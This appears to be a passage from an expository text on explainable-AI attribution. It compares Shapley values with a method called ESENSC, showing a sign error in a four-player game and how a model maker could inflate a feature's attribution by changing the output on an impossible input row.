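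A feature can also receive credit with the wrong sign. Hiraki and colleagues give a four-player game in which adding a player never lowers a coalition's value. Player 1 adds 0.1 when joining a coalition of up to two others and nothing when joining all three. Player 1's Shapley value is 0.075, but ESENSC gives −0.05. A lender using ESENSC could therefore tell an applicant that a feature counted against her when it could only have helped.

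The most serious loss is resistance to manipulation. Suppose a maker raises v({i}) by c, for instance by changing the output on an impossible row in which only feature i has the applicant's value. This adds c/d to the feature's baseline Shapley value, because {i} is only one of many coalitions that matter. The same change adds c/2 − c/(2d) under ESENSC if every feature has at least one nonzero bracket. With two hundred features, the attribution rises by 0.005c under Shapley's rule and by about 0.5c under ESENSC.
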